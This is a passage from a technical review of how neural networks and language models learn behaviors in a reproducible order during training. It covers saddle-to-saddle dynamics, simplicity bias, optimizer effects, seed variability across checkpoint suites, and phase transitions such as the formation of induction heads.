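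Their simulations confirmed that the two causes have different effects. When all modes had the same strength, the linear network learned them together, but the attention model still learned in stages. Adding units made almost no difference to the linear network, while adding heads shortened the attention model's plateaus because the largest starting values among many heads are closer together.

If full-scale transformers behave like the simplified attention model, larger ones may learn behaviors with less time between them. Two behaviors of similar strength could also appear in a different order when the random seed changes, which would contradict the premise that the learning order is reproducible.

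The theory has limits. Networks that start with large random weights have shorter plateaus and generally don't move from saddle to saddle at all. Networks with tanh units, which respond almost linearly to small inputs and level off for large ones, probably don't either. Zhang and colleagues analyzed the course of training only for two-layer networks, although many deeper networks also went through stages in their simulations. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, 2026) likewise suggests that deep ReLU networks visit a series of saddles of increasing rank.

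A theoretical result for other deep networks is less encouraging. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) studied networks with smooth units and a single number as output. When the target combined several features, the features left the first plateau together rather than one by one. They grew in proportions fixed in advance by the data and the target, so a checkpoint from this period would contain some of each.

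Rawal and DeWeese also calculated how long the first plateau lasts. Let $\Gamma$ be the strength of the direct correlation between the inputs $x$ and the target $y$, and let $r$ be the number of layers that start with small weights, of scale $\varepsilon$. Up to a constant, the length of the plateau is

$$\Gamma = \lVert \mathbb{E}[yx] \rVert, \qquad T \sim \frac{1}{\Gamma} \times \begin{cases} 1 & r = 1 \\ \ln(1/\varepsilon) & r = 2 \\ \varepsilon^{-(r-2)} & r \ge 3. \end{cases}$$

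With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second factor is 1 for one small layer, 4.6 for two and 100 for three. Halving the correlation always doubles the learning time. The logarithm for two small layers matches the linear calculation above.

Researchers don't yet know how much of this applies to language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 paper on the state of interpretability, notes that the specialization of attention heads may be related to saddle-to-saddle learning, but nobody has fully established the link in realistic transformers. The theory gives researchers a reason to look for stages in a language model's learning, but they can't yet use it to predict which behavior will come first.

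### Simple statistics and low frequencies

Other researchers define simplicity by the data instead of the network. Biderman and colleagues trace this work to Refinetti and colleagues (2023), who found that networks first learn how the averages of the classes differ. In images, for example, one class might be brighter in the middle on average. The networks then learn how pairs of input values vary together, and only later learn relationships among three or more.

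Belrose and colleagues (2024) extended the finding to real data in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. During training, they tested networks on artificial data that matched the real data only in its simpler statistics. The loss on the artificial data first fell and then rose, because the networks relied on simple statistics at first and later came to depend on complex ones that the artificial data lacked.

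Spectral bias is a different tendency with a similar name. Rahaman and colleagues (2019) and others found that networks learn the low-frequency parts of a function first, meaning the parts that change slowly as the input changes. Unlike averages and correlations, which are properties of the data, frequency is a property of the function that the network learns.

Two made-up examples show that a task can be easy in terms of frequency but hard in terms of the statistics a network needs, or the reverse. Suppose two classes of points on a line have the same average, but one is more spread out. A smooth function, the distance from the center, separates them fairly well, so the task is easy in terms of frequency, but a network has to use the spread because the averages are the same. Now suppose the classes form two tight clusters very close together. The averages separate them, but the function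 has to change abruptly between the clusters.

Biderman and colleagues suggest that both tendencies might come from a preference for patterns that are disproportionately common in the training data. Networks would then favor simple statistics and slow changes only because natural data happens to be full of them, and much of simplicity bias would be an effect of demand. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) makes the related point that simplicity should be measured relative to the data and not on a fixed scale of frequencies. It cites image-denoising networks, which arrange what they learn by smoothness relative to the data.

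OpenFold, an open system that predicts the shapes of proteins, seemed to learn the dimensions of space one after another. Its early checkpoints produced shapes close to the best possible flattened versions of its final predictions. This resembles a linear network learning its strongest modes first, but Biderman and colleagues say it is unclear which theory of simplicity bias, if any, could have predicted it.

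A checkpoint sweep depends only on the order in which a network learns behaviors, and some work on simplicity bias doesn't address that order. Belrose and colleagues describe a study by Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018), who estimated how often a network with random weights would compute each function, counting only the weights that fit the training data perfectly. Training tended to find the functions that came up often. This shows a preference for certain functions at the end of training, but a network could have that preference without learning simple functions first.

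### Sparse parity, a short rule that takes long to learn

Sparse parity, for example, has a short description but is hard to learn. The input is a string of $n$ random bits, and the label is the parity of $k$ of them, with $k$ much smaller than $n$. The network has to find out which $k$ bits determine the label.

The rule is easy to write down. If 3 of the 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible choices, and 15 bits of information are enough to specify one. If 10 matter, the description grows to only 34 bits, but the number of choices rises to about 10 billion.

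A network that learns by gradient descent gets almost no help in searching through these choices. Write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$, so that the parity of three bits becomes their product, $y = x_1x_2x_3$. The correlation of the label with the first bit is then

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,x_1] = \mathbb{E}[x_1^2\,x_2\,x_3] = \mathbb{E}[x_2]\,\mathbb{E}[x_3] = 0.$$

The same holds for the other bits and for every pair, so someone who knows two of the three relevant bits can still only guess. In Rawal and DeWeese's terms, $\Gamma$ is zero. Their theory excludes this case because the target gives the network no direct correlation to start from.

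The target $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ contains the same three-way product, but here the first bit correlates with the target, so the network can pick it up. Once it has learned $x_1$, it needs only one more factor to reach $x_1x_2$, and then one more to reach the full product. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), an experimental comparison of architectures, summarizes work by Abbe and colleagues on this staircase property. Parities are hard to learn mainly because they don't break down into simpler correlations of this kind. The three-way product has the same description in both targets, but its conditional complexity is much lower in the staircase target.

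Networks eventually learn sparse parities. According to Paren's summary, Barak and colleagues (2022) found that the number of steps standard architectures need grows like $n$ raised to a power that increases with $k$, which is close to the theoretical minimum for methods of this type. The weights move gradually toward the solution long before the loss improves.

Vaintrob's argument for degraded models used the idea that training adds circuits roughly in order of complexity. Sparse parities are a problem for this idea if complexity means the length of the shortest description, because they have short descriptions but are learned late. An early checkpoint could therefore lack a confounder with a very small circuit and still contain much larger circuits that the network could build step by step.

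Paren lists half a dozen definitions of "simple function" from the literature. For example, a function may count as simple if it changes slowly, needs few parameters, has a short program, is easy to read off from an untrained network, or has few straight pieces in its boundary between classes. Paren expects most of these definitions to agree outside specially constructed cases. That is plausible for many natural behaviors, but nobody has checked it for the language model behaviors that researchers want to isolate.

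In Paren's own experiments, about half of the bits mattered, so the parities were not sparse. Transformers handled noisy labels better but did poorly on long parities, while plain fully connected networks kept improving with more data. The comparison is loose because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and a lower learning rate.

More surprisingly, transformers could do worse with more data. Models with twice the width, twice as many training steps and 30 times as many distinct examples had lower test accuracy. Their training accuracy also stayed low, so they were learning more slowly, not just failing to generalize. How often examples repeat can therefore affect how hard a behavior is to learn even when every behavior stays equally common, and the formula for demand and complexity doesn't capture this.

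### Description length

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a trade-off between a short rule and accurate predictions. Imagine sending someone the labels of $N$ examples. You can first send a rule $p$, which costs $L(p)$ bits, and then correct its mistakes, at an average of $h(p)$ bits per example. The total is

$$\text{cost}(p, N) = L(p) + N\,h(p).$$

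A simple rule has a low fixed cost and a high cost per example, so it wins when there are few examples. A complex but more accurate rule wins once there are more than

$$N^* = \frac{L(p_{\text{complex}}) - L(p_{\text{simple}})}{h(p_{\text{simple}}) - h(p_{\text{complex}})}.$$

For instance, if the simple rule takes 100 bits and leaves 0.5 bits per example, and the complex rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1 bits per example, the switch comes at 2,250 examples.

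Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits that also carried a color and a small watermark, each of which could help predict the label. In one setup, networks relied on color when they had few training images and on the digit's shape when they had more. In the other, they switched from shape to the watermarks as the number of images grew. The watermarks predicted the label better but required memorizing many patterns. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Making the color less reliable lowered the number of images needed for the switch, and adding watermark patterns raised it. The networks switched gradually, however, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump.

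The way description length was measured partly explains this impressive correlation. The length of the shortest program cannot be computed, so Marty and colleagues instead trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up each network's excess loss before it had learned that feature. A feature that networks learn from few examples therefore counts as simple by definition. A sparse parity has a long description under this measure, which fits its learning time but does not independently explain it.

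The result still has some value because measurements on separate features predicted what happened when the features competed. Researchers might be able to make the same kind of prediction for a target and a confounder if they can build datasets that each contain only one of them.

Applying the theory to checkpoints requires a further assumption, because Marty and colleagues trained a new network for each dataset size. A language model that reads every text only once also sees more examples as training goes on, so its checkpoints might go through similar switches. But the checkpoint at step 20,000 builds on what the model had learned by step 10,000, while each of their networks started from scratch.

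### How the optimizer changes the order

Most of the theory above assumes plain gradient descent, which developers of large language models don't use. Some, including DeepSeek for its V4 model, have recently adopted Muon, an optimizer that in many cases trains models faster than Adam. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that Muon can change what a network learns first.

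Like a linear network, each update to a matrix of weights consists of several independent directions, some strong and some weak. Muon makes them all equally strong. In a linear network, a simplified version of Muon therefore makes the weights of every mode grow at the same constant rate $v$, whatever the size of the mode. With $b = c = vt$, the strength of a mode is

$$a = v^2t^2, \qquad \text{so it reaches its full size } s \text{ at } t = \frac{\sqrt{s}}{v}.$$

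Under simplified Muon, the mode of size 1 is complete at time $1/v$ and the mode of size 4 at time $2/v$. Both have the same strength until time $1/v$, so when the weak mode is complete, the strong one has reached a quarter of its size. Under gradient descent, there was a moment when the network had learned 97% of the strong mode and 10% of the weak one. Simplified Muon produces no such moment, so a checkpoint sweep cannot find a point where the network has learned most of the strong mode but little of the weak one.

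The order does not reverse in every architecture. In a simplified attention model, gradient descent learned one head at a time, while a simplified version of Muon learned all of them together. Muon still finished learning the strongest directions in the data first, but the differences in time were small. A direction eight times as strong as another took half as long to learn.

Dragutinović and colleagues then compared full Muon with ordinary gradient descent on images of digits to which they had added one bright pixel whose position revealed the answer. Muon began to use the pixel early, while gradient descent relied on the digits alone for much longer. But when they made the pixel bright enough, gradient descent learned to use it first, and Muon did better on images without it.

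The optimizer can also affect which mechanism a model learns. In another experiment, small transformers learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, -1 and -3. The transformer trained with gradient descent could then also count in steps of -2, which it had never seen, almost as well as in steps of 2. The transformer trained with Muon could not, and it had learned the different steps more separately and spread the computation more evenly over its attention heads. Presenting the training data in a planned order didn't solve the problem, but making the weights learn in a fixed order helped.

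All of these models were tiny, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave open what Muon does at larger scales. They also point out that nobody knows how to train large models with plain gradient descent, because training becomes unstable. The learning order in a suite of models trained with Adam may therefore differ both from the theory and from the order in a model trained with Muon, even with the same data and architecture.

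## The order in which language models learn

Theories of learning difficulty can't yet predict which of two behaviors a language model will learn first, so researchers have to measure it. Published measurements mostly support the idea that the order is reproducible for broad groups of skills, but they support it less well for individual pairs of behaviors, especially in small models.

### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

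The broadest test so far is *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, which tested ten open models on 91 short tasks throughout training. The models have between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and come from the Pythia, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and LLM360 families. Fifty-three of the tasks are simple, such as copying a string, capitalizing a letter, forming a plural, translating a word or naming a country's capital. The other 38 are composite, and most of them chain simple tasks together. In one, the model has to turn "run" into "RUNNING", which combines a change of word form with a change of case.

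A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where the model answered more than 80% of its examples correctly. The researchers ranked the tasks for each model by that checkpoint, then computed a rank correlation for each of the 45 pairs of models. The correlation is 1 if two models learned the tasks in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with an average of 0.81. All the models learned copying early, followed by changes of case, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. They learned multi-step arithmetic and most of the composite tasks last or not at all.

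These correlations are high given how much the models differ. Amber and CrystalCoder were trained on very different mixtures of text and code, but their correlation was still 0.87. The lowest value, 0.64, was between the smallest Pythia model and the largest OLMo 2 model.

However, some of the agreement comes from tasks that the models never learned. The researchers tied all such tasks for last place, so two models that fail at the same tasks get a high correlation even if they learned the others in different orders. If two models failed at the same 30 of the 91 tasks and learned the other 61 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be about 0.69. With 14 shared failures, it would be 0.39. The real models clearly agree on more than which tasks are too hard, but a correlation of 0.81 overstates how similar their orders are for the tasks that both learn.

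The study also used only about 20 checkpoints per model, so many tasks must tie in the ranking because the model learned them between the same two checkpoints. The checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the order of the tied tasks is stable or random.

The composite tasks allow a more specific test because the researchers know which simple tasks each one contains. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the model learned the composite task no earlier than either part. That count includes ties, so it overstates how often the composite task came later. In 19 comparisons, the model learned the composite task before one of the parts, and in 3 before both. All three involved the task of giving a text's first letter. Networks in the parity experiments also sometimes learned a child task before its parent. Researchers who want a checkpoint that has a simple skill but not the composite skills built on it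 therefore have to check that the composite skills are absent.

The study also found that tasks that a model represents similarly tend to have similar learning curves. For each task, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations over prompts that it answered correctly. They then predicted a composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar averages, without using the composite task's own scores from training. Depending on the model, the predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation over training. Using only simple tasks for the prediction raised the average error in accuracy from about 11 to 24 percentage points. The method could help narrow down which checkpoints to test, but it works only for tasks that the model can already do when researchers record its activations.

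### Absolute and relative thresholds

How much the models agree depends heavily on how learning a task is defined. A model can count as having learned a task when it reaches an absolute threshold, which is a fixed accuracy such as 80%, or a relative threshold, which is a fraction of its own best score on that task. The researchers compared the two definitions for nine of the models, or 36 pairs.

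| A task counts as learned when the model reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% of its own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of its own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The researchers explain that a weak model can pass a relative threshold without being able to do the task. In a hypothetical example, two models both learn to capitalize letters perfectly and reach 50% accuracy after 20 billion tokens. The stronger model eventually translates 90% of words correctly, and it reaches 45%, half its final accuracy, after 200 billion tokens. The weaker model never gets beyond 6%, and it reaches 3% after 10 billion tokens through a few lucky guesses. By the relative definition, the weaker model learned translation before capitalization, and the stronger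 one did the opposite. By the absolute definition, both learned capitalization first, and the weaker model never learned translation.

The individual correlations partly fit this explanation. With the threshold at half of the best score, the three Pythia models correlate at 0.75 to 0.87 with each other, while the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the much stronger OLMo 2 13B correlate at only 0.09. But OLMo 2 7B and 13B, both strong models, correlate at just 0.56. The shared last place is probably another reason for the drop. A model reaches half of its best score on every task where it ever scores above zero, so relative thresholds remove most of the ties that raise the correlation under absolute thresholds.

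Relative thresholds work better when the models end up about equally good. *Language acquisition* (Evanson, Lakretz and King, 2023) trained 48 copies of a small GPT-2 model, differing only in random seed, and tested them on 96 sets of paired sentences, one grammatical or sensible and the other not. It counted a skill as learned once a model reached 90% of its own final accuracy. For the 64 sets on which all the models finished above chance, the average correlation between two copies was 0.74.

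Choosing a checkpoint requires knowing the absolute strength of each behavior, because the target must be strong enough to measure and the confounder too weak to affect the score. A learning curve rescaled so that every behavior ends at 100% doesn't show this. A confounder at 40% of its final strength could be contributing a lot to the score or almost nothing.

A single absolute threshold isn't enough to show that a model has learned one task but not another, because a task that hasn't reached 80% accuracy may already be at 70%. A researcher needs a high threshold for the target and a low one for the confounder, and has to look for a checkpoint with, say, at least 80% accuracy on the target and at most 5% on the confounder. Such a checkpoint may not exist even if the target comes before the confounder in a ranking like the one above.

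### From word frequency to longer phrases

The most consistent pattern across models concerns the statistics of short phrases. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model predicts the next word by counting which words followed the previous n − 1 words in the training data. For example, it uses only how common each word is when n = 1, and the two previous words when n = 3.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the predictions of 1,418 models and checkpoints with n-gram predictions for n from 1 to 5, using tens of thousands of words in natural sentences that did not occur in the training data. In every type of model, the predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then two-word statistics, then three-word statistics, and so on. As the predictions came to match longer n-grams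 better, they matched shorter ones less well, and this decline was larger in bigger models.

To test whether this depends on the transformer architecture, they trained 18 new models, using six seeds for each of three architectures. Two of these architectures, Mamba and RWKV, process text without the usual attention heads. Models with the same seed saw the same text at the same steps. From step 80 on, after about 42 million tokens, the predictions of any two of these models had a correlation of at least 0.93.

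*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) had earlier found something similar for single words. It estimated when four networks learned each of 611 common English words. A word's frequency alone explained 91% to 94% of the variation in when a network learned it, compared with about 1% in children. The networks' predictions first reflected word frequencies, then two-word statistics, before becoming more sophisticated.

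These results are strong evidence that the first stage of learning is reproducible. They are less useful for choosing a checkpoint, because they average over many words. Word frequency, n-grams and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context explained up to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions. The remaining 2% could include all the variation due to a behavior that matters in only a few sentences, such as handling a relative clause correctly.

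The early reliance on frequency is also a problem for sweeps. It appears before almost any behavior a researcher would want to study, so no choice of checkpoint avoids it, and its influence is strongest in the early checkpoints a sweep relies on. Evanson and colleagues found an example when testing subject-verb agreement. Early in training, their models preferred plural verbs in general, so accuracy rose sharply on sentences that needed a plural verb and fell on those that needed a singular one. Later, the two trends reversed. Someone who tested only plural subjects at an early checkpoint would have concluded that the model had learned agreement. Tests at early checkpoints need equal numbers of sentences with singular and plural subjects, even if the final model no longer has the bias.

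### Grammar and word endings

Language models learn grammar in a fairly regular order, at least in the few cases that researchers have examined closely. *Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) used the checkpoints of a small GPT-2 model to study three kinds of knowledge about verbs: transitivity, verb classes and relative clauses. Transitivity is whether a verb takes an object, so something can "astound" a person but can't "fall" a person. Verb classes affect what kind of noun comes next. "Gave it to the" usually leads to a recipient and "went to the" to a place. In a relative clause such as "the person that they sold the land to", no noun should follow the final "to", because "the person" is already its object, but "the person thinks that they sold the land to" still needs one.

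The study measured how much the model's next-word predictions differed between two contexts, rather than scoring answers as right or wrong. The difference is zero if the model treats the contexts alike, so the first lasting rise marks the start of learning. The model began to distinguish transitive from intransitive verbs before step 100, verb classes after step 100, and relative clauses around or after step 1,000. Two other runs with different seeds followed the same sequence.

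However, the model did not learn relative clauses all at once. Learning typically began at step 950 for verbs like "speak with" and at step 1,900 for verbs like "sell to". At a checkpoint between those steps, whether the model appears to have learned relative clauses depends on the verbs in the test. Researchers who use a label like "relative clauses" for a target or a confounder may be combining several behaviors that the model learns at different times.

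For verb classes, the model learned the general pattern first. It treated giving verbs differently from motion verbs about 50 steps before it distinguished between individual verbs within either class. For another pair of classes, it learned both distinctions together. The 50-step gap is encouraging for anyone who wants to study a general rule before word-by-word exceptions can confound it, but it leaves little room for a sweep over checkpoints. Jian and Manning note that they can't tell whether complexity or frequency caused the order, since the structures the model learned later may simply be rarer.

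In 46 of their 48 runs, Evanson and colleagues found that the models learned subject-verb agreement in simple sentences first, then in questions, then across a relative clause. On the relative-clause test, however, the models did no better than chance when a noun close to the verb differed in number from the subject. They had apparently learned to match the verb to a nearby noun, which gives the right answer in many sentences. A stable order of test scores therefore doesn't guarantee that the models were learning the skills the tests are named after.

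The two studies disagree about whether grammatical skills develop one after another. Jian and Manning saw no change in one skill until well after others had begun to change. Evanson and colleagues found that even the skills that took longest began to improve within the first 300 steps. The measurements may account for the difference, because Evanson and colleagues averaged accuracy over groups of tests, so a few early improvements can raise a group's average.

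Language models learn word endings very early. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues compared the probability of correct forms such as "I love books." with that of incorrect ones such as "I love book.", including the period so that the model couldn't continue with "book covers". In Pythia, the probabilities began to rise by about 100 million tokens and leveled off between 1 and 10 billion. By then, the models assigned the correct form roughly 30 times the probability of the incorrect one.

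The same study concludes that models learn word forms before word meanings. To track meaning, it measured how similar a word's internal vector was to its vector in the fully trained model. In Pythia, this similarity began to rise well after 1 billion tokens and leveled off after 100 billion. In Olmo 3, it leveled off at about 2 trillion tokens.

This comparison is weak because the two measures are different. The test of word forms checks whether the model prefers the right answer, while the test of meaning checks whether the vectors have stopped moving, and vectors can keep moving long after a model has learned what a word means. The leveling off also comes about a third of the way through both runs, although Olmo 3 had been trained on 20 times as much text by then. That suggests the measure partly reflects the training schedule, such as the falling learning rate, rather than how much language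 the model has learned.

### Runs that differ only in their seed

PolyPythias, which has ten runs at each of five model sizes, is the best available resource for testing whether a different seed changes the order of learning. Van der Wal and colleagues found that training was mostly stable. Average scores on standard tests rose at similar times in nearly all runs, as did measures of how much grammatical information the models' internal vectors contained.

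Individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two runs chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question, on a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. They suspect the early peak arose because all the models started from the same wrong default answers. Two runs with the same accuracy can therefore get different questions right.

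The changes in the weights were also less regular in the largest models. Van der Wal and colleagues divided each training run into five stages using statistics such as the average size of the weights. Models with 160 million parameters entered the second stage at step 2,000 in every run. Those with 410 million entered it at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps, even excluding two runs whose loss had suddenly spiked. These stages don't correspond to particular behaviors, but they suggest that larger models don't always develop more predictably.

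The timing for single examples varies much more than the averages suggest. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, gave the same Pythia runs a string of characters followed by all but the last character of the same string, and looked for the first checkpoint at which the model's top prediction was the missing character. Runs with different seeds first succeeded at very different steps, and some of the smaller models never did. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, and larger models succeeded earlier on average. Many runs of models with over 100 million parameters still failed a harder task, working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

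The timing also varied between examples of the same task within one run. Baherwani and colleagues identified the 16 attention heads that mattered most for each example in the 410-million-parameter models. The sets for two copying examples overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for randomly chosen heads, so the model seems to use partly the same mechanism even for examples it learns to solve at very different times. In one run, though, the overlap was barely above chance. Measuring the target and the confounder on the texts that the experiment will use is therefore safer than relying on a general test of copying.

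Baherwani and colleagues attribute the random timing to the difficulty of finding the right attention pattern. When they inserted the important heads' attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint into the checkpoint before it, the earlier model could often solve the task too. They also trained small transformers to produce 16 bits, each the parity of three input bits. The parities were equally complex and equally common, and models trained from different seeds learned them in different orders. Saddle-to-saddle theory would lead us to expect this for attention models. When two behaviors are equally common and equally complex, chance may determine which one a model learns first.

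In some cases the seed determines what a model learns. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fit both the correct English rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary, and a wrong rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. On new sentences where the rules give different answers, most six-layer models always followed the correct rule, but some always followed the wrong one. Most three-layer models scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently.

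They found similar splits in two other experiments. In the first, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, one group of runs did well and another failed. The split remained when they replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one. In the second, they randomized the last attention layer and the output layer of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and continued its training with 80 different seeds. With the right amount of practice data, some runs relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions and others did not, while a version three times as large relearned this with every seed. The ordinary training loss varied smoothly from run to run, so it did not reveal these groups.

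Zhao and colleagues compared finished models, so their results can't be used to tell whether the failed runs were slow or permanently stuck. Either is a problem for a sweep. If a run never learns the target, there is no order in which it learned the target and the confounder. Averaging over seeds can also mislead, because a mean accuracy of 70% may come from a mixture of runs near 100% and runs near 0%.

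### From an average order to a single pair

Even a high rank correlation over many tasks leaves room for one particular target and confounder to come in the reverse order. If the learning times in two models follow a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of $\rho$ means that a randomly chosen pair of behaviors comes in the same order in both models with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right).$$

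| Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.64 | 73% |
| 0.74 | 77% |
| 0.81 | 81% |
| 0.93 | 89% |

These percentages are rough because real learning times aren't normally distributed and the rankings contain many ties. Still, they suggest that even at a correlation of 0.81, two models learn about one pair in five in opposite orders.

The pairs that change order between models are mostly those with similar learning times. Under the same assumptions and a correlation of 0.81, two behaviors that are half a standard deviation apart in one model keep their order in the other about 70% of the time, compared with 98% for behaviors two standard deviations apart. This makes reversals less of a problem for sweeps, which need a target and a confounder that are far apart anyway. Copying a short string and multi-step arithmetic are a safe pair, unlike two grammatical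 rules that a model learns within a few hundred steps of each other.

Researchers can check a pair by measuring it in several runs, but ruling out occasional reversals takes many runs. If the target comes first in all ten Pythia runs of one size, the order could still be reversed in up to 26% of runs, at 95% confidence. With three runs, as in Jian and Manning's study, the limit is 63%. The 48 runs of Evanson and colleagues give a much tighter estimate, but only for one set of three skills in one small model.

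Larger models usually have only one public training run. A researcher can measure the order in which the model learns the target and the confounder in that run, which is enough to pick a checkpoint for an experiment on that model. Smaller models trained with many seeds can suggest whether that order is typical, but they are imperfect substitutes because larger models learn some behaviors earlier and more reliably.

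## Phase transitions and the gap between two behaviors

Even if every run learns the target before the confounder, there may be no checkpoint that has one without the other, because the confounder can start to appear while the target is still forming. Suppose the target forms over $d_1$ steps centered on step $t_1$, and the confounder over $d_2$ steps centered on step $t_2$. The gap between them then lasts

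$$t_2 - t_1 - \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}$$

steps, and there is no gap if this number is zero or negative. If the centers are 5,000 steps apart, two behaviors that take 1,000 steps each leave a gap of 4,000 steps, while two that take 6,000 steps each leave none. Sudden learning makes a gap more likely, but behaviors that form slowly can also have one if they are far enough apart.

### Transitions in behavior, mechanism and loss

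Most of the evidence on sudden learning comes from research on phase transitions, a term that covers several kinds of change. A phase transition in behavior is a rapid change in a score for the model's outputs, such as its accuracy on a grammar test. A phase transition in mechanism is a rapid change inside the network, such as the formation of a new type of attention head. A phase transition in the loss is a stretch of training in which the average loss falls much faster than just before or after. (In singular learning theory, the term refers to changes in the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over weights.)

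Any of these can happen without the others. A mechanism can form before it affects any score, and a behavior that matters for only a few words can appear suddenly without visibly changing the average loss.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, date a transition by finding where a curve bends upward most sharply. For a score $f$ and an interval $\Delta$,

$$\text{break}(f, \Delta) = \arg\max_t \big( [f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)] \big).$$

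If accuracy is 10% at step 10,000, 12% at step 20,000 and 60% at step 30,000, the formula's value at step 20,000 is (60 − 12) − (12 − 10) = 46 percentage points. The formula finds where a rise starts, so applying it to the confounder gives the end of the gap. It doesn't find the start of the gap, which is when the target finishes rising. The formula also identifies a step for any curve, even a smooth one, so its result is not evidence that a transition took place.

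### Scores that make gradual learning look sudden

Some apparent transitions come from the choice of score. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger language models had improved smoothly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that they replotted the results with continuous scores and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some real jumps might exist.

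Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its accuracy is $p^{10}$.

| Probability of each token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

This can create a false gap in a checkpoint sweep. A confounder with 0.1% accuracy looks absent, but the model may already get half the individual tokens right. If the experiment measures the probability of a single next word, the confounder could be contributing a lot to that probability. The safest choice is to measure the confounder in the same units as the score it might distort.

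*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends further checks before anyone claims a jump. These include separating easy examples from hard ones, since averaging over both can create an apparent threshold, and looking for internal measures that change before the score does.

Some jumps in performance remain when it is measured differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two collections of multiple-choice exams. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the squared error of the probabilities all began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain value. But this shows only a tipping point in the loss. The improvement after that point could still take many thousands of steps, because the loss falls very slowly late in training.

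Jumps between model sizes are even weaker evidence for a gap. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found that when only the larger models do well on a task, they still learn it gradually during training, and their scores vary a lot from checkpoint to checkpoint.

### Induction heads

The formation of induction heads is the clearest case in which behavior, mechanism and loss all change together. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured how well each used context by comparing its average loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Before the transition, the loss was less than 0.15 lower on the later token. Afterwards it was about 0.4 lower, which means the model gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 (by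 geometric mean).

The change happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, or 1% to 2% of the way through training for large models. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. Such a bump is unusual because the loss is averaged over so many behaviors that even learning arithmetic would barely change it.

Timing alone doesn't prove that the heads caused the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. An induction head normally relies on a head in an earlier layer to pass information about each token to the next position. One-layer models therefore can't form induction heads, and they never showed the sharp improvement. When the researchers let every head mix in information from the previous token directly, one-layer models showed it too, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing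 the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit of context.

The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model and didn't remove any heads. They also point out that a shared cause, such as the model learning to combine layers at all, might enable other mechanisms at the same time. This would be a problem for a sweep because copying and the other new behaviors would appear in the same window, with no gap between them.

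The transition is also short compared with the usual spacing of checkpoints. Only one Pythia checkpoint, step 2,000 at 4.2 billion tokens, falls within the 2.5 to 5 billion token range of the transition. A researcher can still use a checkpoint from before the transition to study a behavior in a model without induction heads. That model will make some use of context, though, since the difference in loss was already above zero.

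### Syntactic attention and grammar

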